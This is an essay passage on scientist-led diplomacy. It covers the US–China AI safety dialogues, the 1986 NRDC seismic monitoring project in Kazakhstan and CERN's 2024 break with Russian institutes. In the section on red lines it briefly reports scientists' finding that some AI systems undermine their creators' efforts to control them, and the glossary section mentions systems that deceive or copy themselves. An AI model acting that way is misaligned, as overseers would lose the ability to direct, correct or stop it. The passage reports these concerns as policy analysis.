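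Progress has been uneven. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the talks of 2019 to 2024 advanced "haltingly" because of growing strategic differences. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, calls the path "very jagged" and says some meetings seem to achieve nothing while others achieve a good deal.

The most tangible product is a glossary. At the ninth round, in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including autonomous weapons systems. They compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published, as Brookings explains, and did not try to negotiate common ones because that would have produced the lowest common denominator. The American and Chinese glossaries appeared separately in August 2024, so the reader has to put them side by side. At the twelfth round the teams proposed 20 more terms, all related to risk, and each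 side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Only one further term, "loss of control", followed in January 2026.

The American experts define loss of control in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) as "a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". They list some possible causes, such as a system's capacity to deceive people or copy itself. The Chinese experts found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing, so they start from the ordinary word *shikong* (失控). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) gives it two meanings. The first, which is close to the American definition, is that humans lose the ability to operate and manage a system. The second is that a person or machine no longer works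 according to set rules or human wishes.

Suppose a chatbot breaks one of its developer's rules, and the developer notices and switches it off. This is not a loss of control under the American definition, because people could still oversee the system and stop it. Under the broader Chinese definition, the chatbot was arguably out of control as soon as it broke the rule. If the two governments promised to warn each other whenever they lost control of an AI system, Beijing might expect far more warnings than Washington thought it had agreed to send.

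The two sides' definitions differ more for weapons. The American experts call a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can still override it. The Chinese experts, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), repeat their government's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons. A weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, operates without human involvement throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately and can evolve by learning. Few if any militaries would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would constrain China very little. American negotiators who read "autonomous weapon" in their own sense could badly misjudge a Chinese offer to ban the unacceptable kind.

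Comparing definitions is useful even if neither side changes its mind. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who took part, told China Daily that the purpose was "understanding why we define things differently". The work is also slow. The teams were still clarifying "loss of control" in Munich a month after publishing their definitions of it.

### A research agenda and a report for governments

The Singapore Consensus deals with what scientists should study. The first edition came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025, and 88 people from 11 countries signed it, according to China Focus. A larger group contributed to the 2026 edition. The first edition divides the field into assessment, development and control. Assessment includes evaluations such as the one the laboratories in Beijing and California want to run. Development means building systems that do what their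 designers intend. Control covers monitoring systems in use and intervening when something goes wrong.

Rivals can accept a joint list of research problems fairly easily because it commits nobody to fund the research or share the results. The list is useful because scientists in either country can cite it as evidence that a problem is worth working on and that colleagues abroad agree.

Many of the same people worked on the International AI Safety Report, but the British government commissioned it. It did so around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and engaged Bengio to lead the work. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the expert advisory panel for the first full edition, of January 2025, and Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior adviser. Both had already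 signed IDAIS statements.

At IDAIS the scientists choose the subject and tell governments what to do about it. In the report they answer a question from governments about what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. This gives them less freedom, but officials are more likely to read a document they asked for. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, cited the report's latest edition in her essay in Xiao and colleagues for the two dangers she thought deserved particular attention, cyberattacks and biological misuse.

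### Concordia AI and the Chinese association

Much of this contact happens through a few Chinese organisations. One is Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. Its founder, Brian Tse, was previously an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. Concordia has written reports on AI safety with the Carnegie Endowment, and it ran the safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report. Concordia can therefore explain each side's research to the other, and at a major Chinese conference it has standing that a foreign group would struggle to get.

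The China AI Safety and Development Association is much closer to the state and presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues date its launch to February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. It may seem older because Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that September he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name almost identical to the association's Chinese one. However, Singer and colleagues found no official announcement of the association that year.

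The association is a coalition of existing bodies. Tsinghua is at its centre, and other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has government backing, and two research organisations under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One of these two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also provides services to the military industry. Fu Ying has written that the association had "government support", but it is unclear which part of the government gave it. In mid-2025 the association had no apparent staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. The association does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

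The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that its founders wanted to stress safety abroad while keeping development first at home. The association gives foreign scientists who work with it a convenient point of contact with most of the important Chinese institutions, but they have to assume that anything they tell it may reach a ministry.

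### Documents and conduct

It is easy to count what these meetings have produced on paper. Whether anyone behaves differently because of them is harder to establish.

The association is the best evidence that the dialogues have had influence in China. Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng and Fu, whom Singer and colleagues identify as its notable builders, have all signed IDAIS statements. At its launch, the association circulated a document that called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for systems that might cause a catastrophe. The scientists had proposed red lines in Beijing and discussed early-warning thresholds in Venice, so ideas from the dialogues do seem to have reached an institution with official support. However, Singer and colleagues give much of the credit to the Bletchley summit and to the example of the British and American institutes. They also suspect that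 the Chinese government mainly wanted a place in international discussions.

The evidence from companies is weaker. At an official summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer to promise a safety framework with defined risk thresholds. Its chief executive had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing two months earlier, so the meeting may have helped. But ByteDance's head of research signed the same statement, and Singer and colleagues do not list ByteDance among the three Chinese companies that had joined the Seoul commitments by early 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, later signed a domestic version modelled on the Seoul text, which came out of talks between governments and companies.

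According to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, the results of its talks include an agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024, but nothing shows that either of them got it from the dialogue, and officials could easily have reached it on their own. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the talks with helping to prepare the first official US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024. Hass calls that meeting "shambolic", so any preparation the talks provided was not enough.

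The red lines have had the clearest test, and by the scientists' own account, developers appear to have crossed at least two of them within about two years. In March 2024 the scientists asked that nobody develop AI that deceives its creators or helps people carry out cyberattacks. In July 2025 they reported that some systems already undermined their creators' efforts to control them. In April 2026 they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system.

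### Objections and replies

One complaint is that the participants select themselves. Of the 47 people whom IDAIS lists as signatories of its first three statements, 11 signed all three, and two of those 11 run the Safe AI Forum. People who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic risks from AI are likely to believe in those risks already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most AI researchers think, and even weaker evidence of opinion in Washington. According to China Focus, the Americans in these dialogues and the experts who brief Congress on competition with China work in largely separate professional circles. IDAIS has met twice in China and presented its statements to senior Chinese officials both times, but it has never met in the United States.

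The organisers can fairly answer that participants in a private meeting need not represent wider opinion. They want people who understand the subject and whose views will be heard at home. They have found such people on the Chinese side, such as Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The American side is weaker on this point.

Critics also object that the statements commit nobody to anything. Dong Ting, who is involved in the process, makes a version of this argument in Dong (2025), *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* She describes repeated conferences where experts identify shared risks and call for cooperation, while the competition between states continues unchanged. She suggests that defining the risks has become part of the competition, because countries and companies promote the account that suits their interests. She does not conclude that the meetings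 are useless, and sees the disagreements as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology.

Edelman accepts that his group has no power to commit anyone and argues that this is useful. Unofficial experts can explore ideas that officials could not raise, and governments keep "total deniability" if the ideas go badly. Officials also have no time for what he calls "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies", so they rely on outsiders to do the groundwork. He claims that Track 2 may give officials better ideas than they would otherwise have had, but not that it has special access. This defence is modest and believable, but it makes the dialogues very hard to judge, because a government that wants deniability will not say where it got an idea.

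The most awkward objection is that Chinese members may not be free to say what they think. Senior university leaders in China are generally Communist Party officials, and Singer and colleagues write that this keeps research priorities in line with national goals. In February 2025, Fu Ying argued that open-source AI is safer in some respects than closed systems because outsiders can find its faults, while Bengio has warned of the dangers of openness. Fu may well believe what she wrote, but there are some grounds for suspicion because her position also suited a country whose companies lead in releasing open models.

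Some evidence suggests that Chinese scientists speak freely. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao told a Chinese audience that without action "we are going to be eliminated" by AI, a much stronger warning than any from the Chinese leadership at the time. He and Zhang also signed the London statement, which recommends delaying the release of dangerous models, open-weight ones in particular. That advice would be costly for Chinese companies. Either the two men felt free to give it or the authorities did not mind, and it is impossible to tell which from the text alone. This doubt matters more when a Chinese scientist gives an opinion than when he reports a measurement that his foreign colleagues could repeat.

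## A private test-ban experiment: American seismologists in the Soviet Union, 1986

In July 1986 a team of American seismologists began recording tremors in Kazakhstan, less than 200 kilometres from the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site. They worked under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental charity. The US government was not a party to the agreement, and it opposed the complete ban on nuclear tests that NRDC hoped to advance. Unlike Pugwash and the AI dialogues, which produced mostly arguments and recommendations, this project produced measurements that other scientists could check.

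### The offer

The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal because the Soviet government refused an American demand for up to five inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who conceived the project, wrote that every US president from Eisenhower to Carter had sought a complete ban and that verification had been the main obstacle. He called Reagan the only president to actively oppose a ban.

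Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, that foreigners could set up seismometers around the test site near Semipalatinsk. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) calls the offer an "astonishing reversal" of Soviet secrecy. Velikhov was a vice-president of the Academy and a friend of Gorbachev, and he had already discussed arms cuts with Americans in talks that grew out of Pugwash. Von Hippel's American co-author Cochran was already arguing for stations around both countries' test sites.

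Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov had just returned from Chernobyl, where he was advising on stopping the release of radioactivity. On 22 May Cochran presented his plan for stations run jointly by Americans and Soviets, and on 28 May Velikhov signed an agreement with Adrian DeWind, NRDC's chairman. Velikhov urged the Americans to come within about a month, long before the United States was likely to admit a Soviet team.

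### A million dollars in three weeks

NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. Cochran thanked "American foundations, individual funders, and the public" but named none of them. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put first-year costs at $2.4 million, which made the project the charity's largest initiative yet. Charles Archambeau of the University of Colorado took charge of the seismic research. He persuaded Jonathan Berger and James Brune of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego to equip and send a team. Scripps lent most of the instruments. The US government granted the export licence in a little over a week.

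The team reached Moscow on 4 July and set up the first station on 9 July, at Karkaralinsk. By the end of August there were three stations. Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987), in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, explain that the stations met the specifications for a planned global network, so they were also useful to seismologists with no interest in arms control. Scripps then bought over $600,000 worth of better equipment, including sensitive seismometers for boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there is less surface noise. The Soviet side built the vaults, brought in trailers and ran power lines to the sites.

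Velikhov said the authorities had agreed to let Soviet scientists cooperate with the Americans independently, according to a July 1986 newspaper report, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. Party records show that the scientists had little independence. On 9 July, the day the first station went up, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the work in *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986). The resolution put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and required all the foreign specialists to come through the Academy. It also ordered an interview with Velikhov in Pravda and a television story from one of the stations.

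Cochran believed that Velikhov had approval for the basic idea by 28 May. However, von Hippel and his co-authors recall strong opposition in the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, and suggest that NRDC's speed helped. If they are right, Velikhov took a considerable risk in signing.

Before he left, one of the American seismologists told a reporter he had "a strong suspicion" that the Soviets had motives "other than just scientific" (Los Angeles Times, *UC San Diego Seismologists*). The order for publicity shows that he was right. He added, also correctly, that this did not stop the team from doing valuable experiments. A government's motives for admitting a seismometer do not affect the readings.

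### The quarrel over yields

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both said they would keep to the limit, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, partly because of doubts that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

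To estimate the size of a distant explosion, seismologists first measure the height of the arriving waves and correct for distance, which gives a magnitude, written mb. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means waves ten times as high. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to earlier explosions of known yield. American seismologists had fitted theirs mainly to tests in Nevada.

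The trouble is that the rock under Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan, as explained in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

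Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.1. The Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.69, which is a yield of about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75, or 2.2, which is a yield of about 158 kilotons.

Even an estimate of 158 kilotons would not prove a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that most seismologists thought they could measure yields of this size to within a factor of 1.5, so the true yield could easily lie between about 106 and 238 kilotons. Another formula for the Kazakh site, which the National Academies quote from work published in 1996, gives 139 kilotons for the same magnitude, which is within the limit.

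Nobody in Washington had a reliable Semipalatinsk formula in 1986, because the Soviet Union had not disclosed the yields of its tests. US officials corrected for the difference in rock, but according to Cochran they did not correct enough. At a yield of 158 kilotons, the Nevada and Semipalatinsk formulas differ by 0.4 magnitude units. An analyst who subtracted only 0.2 units from the measured magnitude before using the Nevada formula would estimate the yield at about 280 kilotons and conclude that the Soviets were cheating.

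Seismologists could use the stations in Kazakhstan to measure the correction without recording a Soviet explosion. A wave loses as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. If the Kazakh stations recorded a Nevada test, seismologists could work out the loss along the path and apply it to Soviet tests recorded in Nevada.

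But by the time the project had much data, other people had largely won the argument over Soviet cheating. Cochran said in April 1987 that more exhaustive analyses had made the evidence of cheating "evaporate", and claimed only that his team's preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. Some of the first statistical studies to reach this conclusion came from Lawrence Livermore, a US government weapons laboratory. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. It also found that the same methods put about as many American tests over the limit, as expected from random error.

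### Small and hidden tests

NRDC had more to contribute on the harder question of whether a complete ban could be verified. A country that wanted to cheat could set off a small bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. This can make the signal 70 times smaller at low frequencies, but probably only 7 to 10 times smaller at high frequencies. Whether seismologists could detect such a test therefore depended partly on how well high-frequency waves travel through Soviet rock, which American scientists had never been able to study near the Kazakh site.

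Archambeau and two colleagues had argued in 1986 that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit even against this kind of cheating. He was helping to test his own theory, and it would have been better if someone else had directed the research. The early data from Kazakhstan agreed with his assumptions.

In September 1987 the two teams set off three chemical explosions of known size. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced a recording of one explosion, of about ten tons, made 255 kilometres away. The signal is clear even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time. But larger charges did not always produce stronger signals. Khalturin and colleagues report that the largest charge, of 20 tons, blew out of the ground and registered a magnitude of only 2.7, while two charges of 9 tons registered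 3.05 and 3.1.

Experts accepted that the high-frequency data were good but disagreed about the smallest test that a network inside the Soviet Union could reliably monitor, with estimates ranging from 1 to 10 kilotons. Data from three stations on granite around a single test site could not settle the question for such a large country.

### Switches and visas

In July 1986 the Soviet government had not decided whether the Americans could record its tests if it resumed them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). When it resumed testing on 26 February 1987, it did not allow them to. A few days before each test, a military official flew to each station, where the instruments were shut down and sealed. He returned the day after the test, but the Americans had trouble getting their people to the stations to restart the instruments, and in the first weeks the stations were off about half the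 time.

Cochran replied that the project was meant to show that seismologists could detect *unannounced* tests, and they did not need to record the announced ones to do that. He added that the Soviets had never announced their tests before and now told NRDC about them in advance. This is a reasonable defence of the project as a demonstration, but the stations were not yet a means of verification, because a country cannot rely on a monitoring station that the other side may switch off.

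The American government obstructed the other half of the exchange. NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists in September 1986 to help choose sites around the Nevada test site. US officials delayed their visas past their planned departure date, then ruled that the visitors could see the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the administration's preferred way to measure yields.

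CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers calculate the yield from how fast this happens. The method is accurate to within a factor of about 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, but it requires foreign staff at the test site for each explosion and cannot detect secret tests. The administration wanted the Soviet government to accept it as a condition for ratifying the 1974 treaty. The Soviet side answered that a group of young seismologists was the wrong delegation to judge it.

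The Soviet scientists refused the condition and got seven days in the country. The Americans took them to La Jolla in California, where the two teams chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps. Cochran gave reporters a slightly different explanation at the time, saying that the officials objected because the Soviet scientists did not represent their government (Los Angeles Times, 1986). That would be a strange reason, since the same officials wanted those scientists to attend a demonstration meant for government experts.

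The work in Nevada went ahead despite the restrictions. The agreement placed the stations on land that the US government did not own, and in February 1987 a team from the University of Nevada put temporary instruments at all three sites without any Soviet help. The administration was also divided over the project. NRDC consulted the State Department often, met Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official who had criticised the project in public, and reported "quiet encouragement and assistance" from inside the executive branch. The quick export licence fits this account, because officials determined to stop the project could have refused the licence and kept the seismologists' instruments in the United States.

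### The official experiment of 1988

Two years after the first station opened, the two governments carried out a much larger exercise, the Joint Verification Experiment. Each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from the other country measured the yield on the spot. The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988 (White House, 1988) and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September. A verification protocol followed, and the 1974 treaty came into force in 1990.

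At least three groups have received credit for this. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits von Hippel, Velikhov, the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev and "especially" Cochran with proposing the joint tests and breaking the deadlock. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits experts from the two countries' weapons laboratories, who met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The Reagan administration called the experiment the result of "a U.S. initiative" in a 1988 statement kept by the Reagan Library.

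The order of events partly supports each of them. Reagan invited Soviet experts to watch CORRTEX in April 1986, a month before NRDC signed its agreement, so NRDC did not prompt the American half of the experiment. That summer, shortly after Moscow approved the private expedition, the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification (Los Angeles Times, *It's Encouraging*).

The private scientists are more likely to have influenced the Soviet half. In February 1987 Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow to compare CORRTEX with new seismic methods. He invited experts from the American weapons laboratories, but they did not come. Five months later, Soviet officials proposed at the government talks that each country measure one of the other's tests by both methods. By then the Soviet military also had a year's experience of foreigners working near its test site. The private project quite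 likely made the Soviet proposal easier, but this is an inference from the dates and Velikhov's position. Gorbachev wanted limits on testing anyway and might have made the same offer without the project.

It is also doubtful that the official experiment served NRDC's purpose in going to Kazakhstan, which was to show that a complete ban was verifiable. The two governments used their joint tests to settle how to measure explosions that would remain legal. Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official under Reagan, wrote in 1988 that the more time people spent on experiments with yield monitoring, the easier it would be to "stave off" demands for a complete ban. Cochran quoted him to the Senate as evidence that this had been the plan all along (Cochran, 1990, *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*).

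### Congress and the seismic network

The project seemed to have a quick effect in Congress. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the House the first seismogram from Kazakhstan. The House then voted 234 to 155 to cut off 1987 funding for nuclear tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union stayed below the same limit and accepted American monitoring. NRDC believed that its work had led to the vote.

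But support for a ban was already strong. In February, before any agreement with the Academy, the House had voted 268 to 148 to ask Reagan to resume negotiations. Christopher Paine, who worked on the bill for Markey, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that its success astonished even supporters of a ban. He stresses that he designed it to bind both countries equally. The seismogram probably helped by making the monitoring condition look realistic. Congress dropped the measure that autumn, after the administration agreed to submit the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty to the Senate.

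The stations themselves are the clearest link between the private and official work. Within four years, they went from a charity's temporary project to part of the treaty's monitoring system. In June 1987 NRDC and the Academy agreed to move the three stations and add two more. In April 1988 a consortium of American research institutions and the US Geological Survey took over the American side, which Congress funded through the Defense Department's research agency. Four of the new stations were running when the Soviet half of the joint experiment took place. The negotiators later named two of these, Arti and Obninsk, among the three stations that the United States would use to measure Soviet tests under the treaty. The network was also to operate during every Soviet test, which the Soviet military had not allowed in 1987.

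### A warhead on a cruiser

Velikhov and NRDC arranged further visits, with members of Congress and American journalists as observers. In 1987 they took a group to a radar being built in Siberia, at a site the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow. The Soviet government began to tear it down in 1990.

Their boldest experiment took place on 5 July 1989 in the Black Sea, off Yalta. The two superpowers were negotiating nuclear arms cuts and disagreed about cruise missiles on ships, because it was unclear how an inspector could tell whether a missile carried a nuclear warhead. The Soviet navy provided the cruiser Slava, carrying one nuclear-armed missile. Cochran's team held a gamma-ray detector against the launch tube and found the signatures of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of a nuclear weapon. The readings did not reveal details of the warhead's design. Soviet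 scientists also used a helicopter to measure neutrons from the warhead.

The conditions were favourable, since the launcher stood in the open with no shielding. The portable detector probably had a range of about four metres, so an inspector would have to come aboard. The experiment showed that inspection was possible if a navy cooperated, but not that anyone could find a warhead the navy was trying to hide.

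Yuli Khariton, the senior Soviet weapons designer, objected to lending the warhead, but his government overruled him. According to Cochran (1989), the US government also opposed the experiment. Cochran complained that the US had agreed in December 1987 to joint experiments on such missiles and had done nothing since. He thought it feared results that would weaken its position in the negotiations.

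### Whose consent mattered

NRDC bypassed the American government with the Soviet government's help. Von Hippel (2013) explains in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that the Soviet scientists had influence with Gorbachev but knew their proposals also had to succeed in Washington, so they looked for American organisations that shared their aims. NRDC gave Moscow a way to reach Congress and the American public while the administration was refusing to discuss a ban.

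There would have been no stations in Kazakhstan if Gorbachev had opposed a test ban, even if Reagan had wanted one. No Soviet scientist could have invited foreigners to Semipalatinsk against the Party's wishes, whereas American law left NRDC free to raise money, hire seismologists and put instruments on private land whether or not the president approved.

A joint test of AI models by laboratories in Beijing and California would probably depend on the Chinese government's consent, much as the 1986 experiment depended on Soviet consent, because Chinese research bodies are so close to the state. The US government's tolerance would matter too. NRDC needed one export licence, for seismometers, which the US government could have refused but granted.

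## Laboratories owned by states: CERN and the proposals for a "CERN for AI"

The seismologists of 1986 started with private money and received public money later, but the physicists behind CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, went to governments first. After the Second World War, they persuaded governments to sign a treaty and pay for a European laboratory, and they relied on the treaty to keep those governments out of the research.

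People who want a large international laboratory for AI often call it a "CERN for AI". CERN is a good model in that Soviet and Western physicists worked together there for decades. But its member states own it, and in 2024 they used that power to end its work with Russian institutes.

### How states came to own it

In 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded UNESCO to pass a resolution supporting regional research laboratories. European physicists wanted a large particle accelerator to study high-energy collisions, but no university could afford one, so governments took over. They met in Paris in December 1951 and in Geneva in February 1952, and 11 of them set up a provisional council to plan the laboratory.

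The council had 18 months to draft a permanent convention and met its deadline, according to CERN's *The convention is complete*. Nine countries signed it on 1 July 1953 and three more signed later. The 12 founders listed in CERN's archive were all Western or neutral countries except Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow. The convention came into force on 29 September 1954, more than four years after Rabi's resolution.

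CERN's founders were friendly and neutral states, and included neither the United States nor the Soviet Union. The laboratory later let rivals in as guests. It is therefore weaker evidence that rivals can own a laboratory together than its admirers suggest.

### What the convention protects

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives the laboratory the narrow purpose of fundamental research on high-energy particles and cosmic rays. The laboratory may not work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or make them generally available. These two rules support each other, because a government that can read everything the laboratory finds has less reason to fear that another member will gain secret knowledge from it.

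The convention also bars staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government, and the member states promise not to influence them. CERN agrees separately with each state on the legal privileges and immunities that it and its staff need there.

Governments exercise their power through the Council, which approves programmes, adopts the budget and appoints the director-general. Each state may send up to two delegates, and the convention does not require either to be a scientist. They are often civil servants from science ministries, according to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), and some countries also send their ambassadors to the UN in Geneva. The Council decides ordinary questions by simple majority, but it needs two-thirds of all members to approve a new programme or choose a director-general. Admitting a new member requires unanimity,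 so any member government can keep a rival out.

CERN's member states contribute in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years, though the Council can cap a country's share. Each member has one vote, however much it pays, and normally loses that vote if it owes more than two years' contributions.

The director-general may accept private gifts if their conditions do not conflict with CERN's purposes. So far they have been a minor source of money. CERN's foundation raised a little over 17 million Swiss francs between 2014 and 2025, according to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025). At the same session, the Council heard about private pledges towards a possible new collider, so donors may become more important, though they would still have no vote under the present convention.

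CERN's member states must make it easier for people and information to move between them, but each keeps its own rules on entry and residence and may withhold information for security reasons. Even with a treaty, the laboratory can therefore lose a scientist because a state refuses a visa.

### Soviet and Russian physicists at CERN

The Soviet Union and its allies set up the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, a town north of Moscow, in response to CERN. Gianotti (2024), then CERN's director-general, wrote in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* that the two laboratories have worked together since 1957. CERN also made formal arrangements with institutes in Russia from 1967, and it imposed no sanctions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

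After the Cold War, Russia helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator. Engineers melted down more than a million brass shell casings from an old Soviet navy stockpile for one of the collider's detectors. Before 2022, CERN had suspended cooperation with a country only once, when it cut off Yugoslavia in 1992 after a UN Security Council resolution on the war in Bosnia.

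Throughout this time, Soviet and Russian physicists worked at CERN under agreements between the laboratory and their country, which was never a member and had no vote. This arrangement made cooperation easy to begin, because it didn't require amending the convention or getting the members' unanimous consent. It also let the members end the cooperation without Moscow's consent.

### The break with Russia

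On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and barred new projects with Russian institutions. In June it said it intended to let CERN's agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse in 2024, but it put off the final decision.

CERN's cooperation agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023). Russia's would therefore have continued if the Council had done nothing, and ending it required a two-thirds majority, or 16 of the 23 members. The Geneva Observer reports that 17 members voted on 15 December 2023 to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November.

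Scientists had little say in this. Several Council delegates hinted to The Geneva Observer that they would vote as their governments told them to, and an ambassador in Geneva said the real discussions took place in governments and ministries. John Ellis, a physicist who worked at CERN for 38 years, thought the British line came from the very top of the government. Most of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, but their account fits the convention, which forbids the staff, but not the delegates, to take instructions from governments.

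About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes, including several hundred from Dubna, worked with CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine, according to *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (Physics Today, 2024). Many had already left or moved by September 2024. CERN then expected the end of its agreement with Russia to affect about 500 people, according to *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024), an agency report in Dawn.

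The Council's decision applied to institutes rather than nationalities, so Russian scientists could stay if they found a job at a university elsewhere, and about 90 did. CERN gave priority to people who could not safely go home, some of whom had signed statements against the war, and to those essential to its machines. In 2023 its management had told the Council that 55 of the Russian and Belarusian scientists were "mission critical" for the collider. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

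The other partners also had to replace Russia's contributions. CERN's research director told Physics Today that Russia had been providing 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments, plus equipment worth 50 million for upgrades. Swissinfo puts the loss to the collider's upgrade at 40 million and Russia's share of the experiments' budget at 4.5 percent. CERN has coped, and its managers reported stable running and excellent availability in 2025, but some experiments may have lost expertise, which would not show in the accelerator's performance.

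Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on the collider's ATLAS experiment, supported the break, saying that Russian institutes backed the war and worked on military projects. Another supporter, Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union and its successors, said that the Cold War was a poor precedent because Ukraine was "a hot war". Physicists in the Science4Peace Forum, formed in March 2022, opposed the break. They argued that sanctions put no pressure on the Russian government and isolated colleagues who had taken risks to oppose it.

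The forum also asked whether countries such as China would still fund projects from which their partners might exclude them. This is a serious problem for any AI laboratory shared by rivals. A state that pays for part of a shared machine will want to know that it can still use the machine in a crisis, when its partners will be most tempted to shut it out.

### The names on the papers

CERN's experiments are collaborations among many institutes, and they make some important decisions themselves. For example, as Western governments and funders imposed sanctions, scientists in the LHC experiments had to decide whether to publish papers that listed Russian institutes beside their own. They argued for a year and held back publications in the meantime.

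In early 2023 the experiments' boards voted on three options, according to slides by Parsamyan and Tessarotto (2023), and all four large LHC experiments adopted the most popular one. Authors at Russian or Belarusian institutes, or at Dubna, still sign with their own names, but their institute is identified only as one that has a cooperation agreement with CERN. The journal receives the full list of institutes, which readers cannot see.

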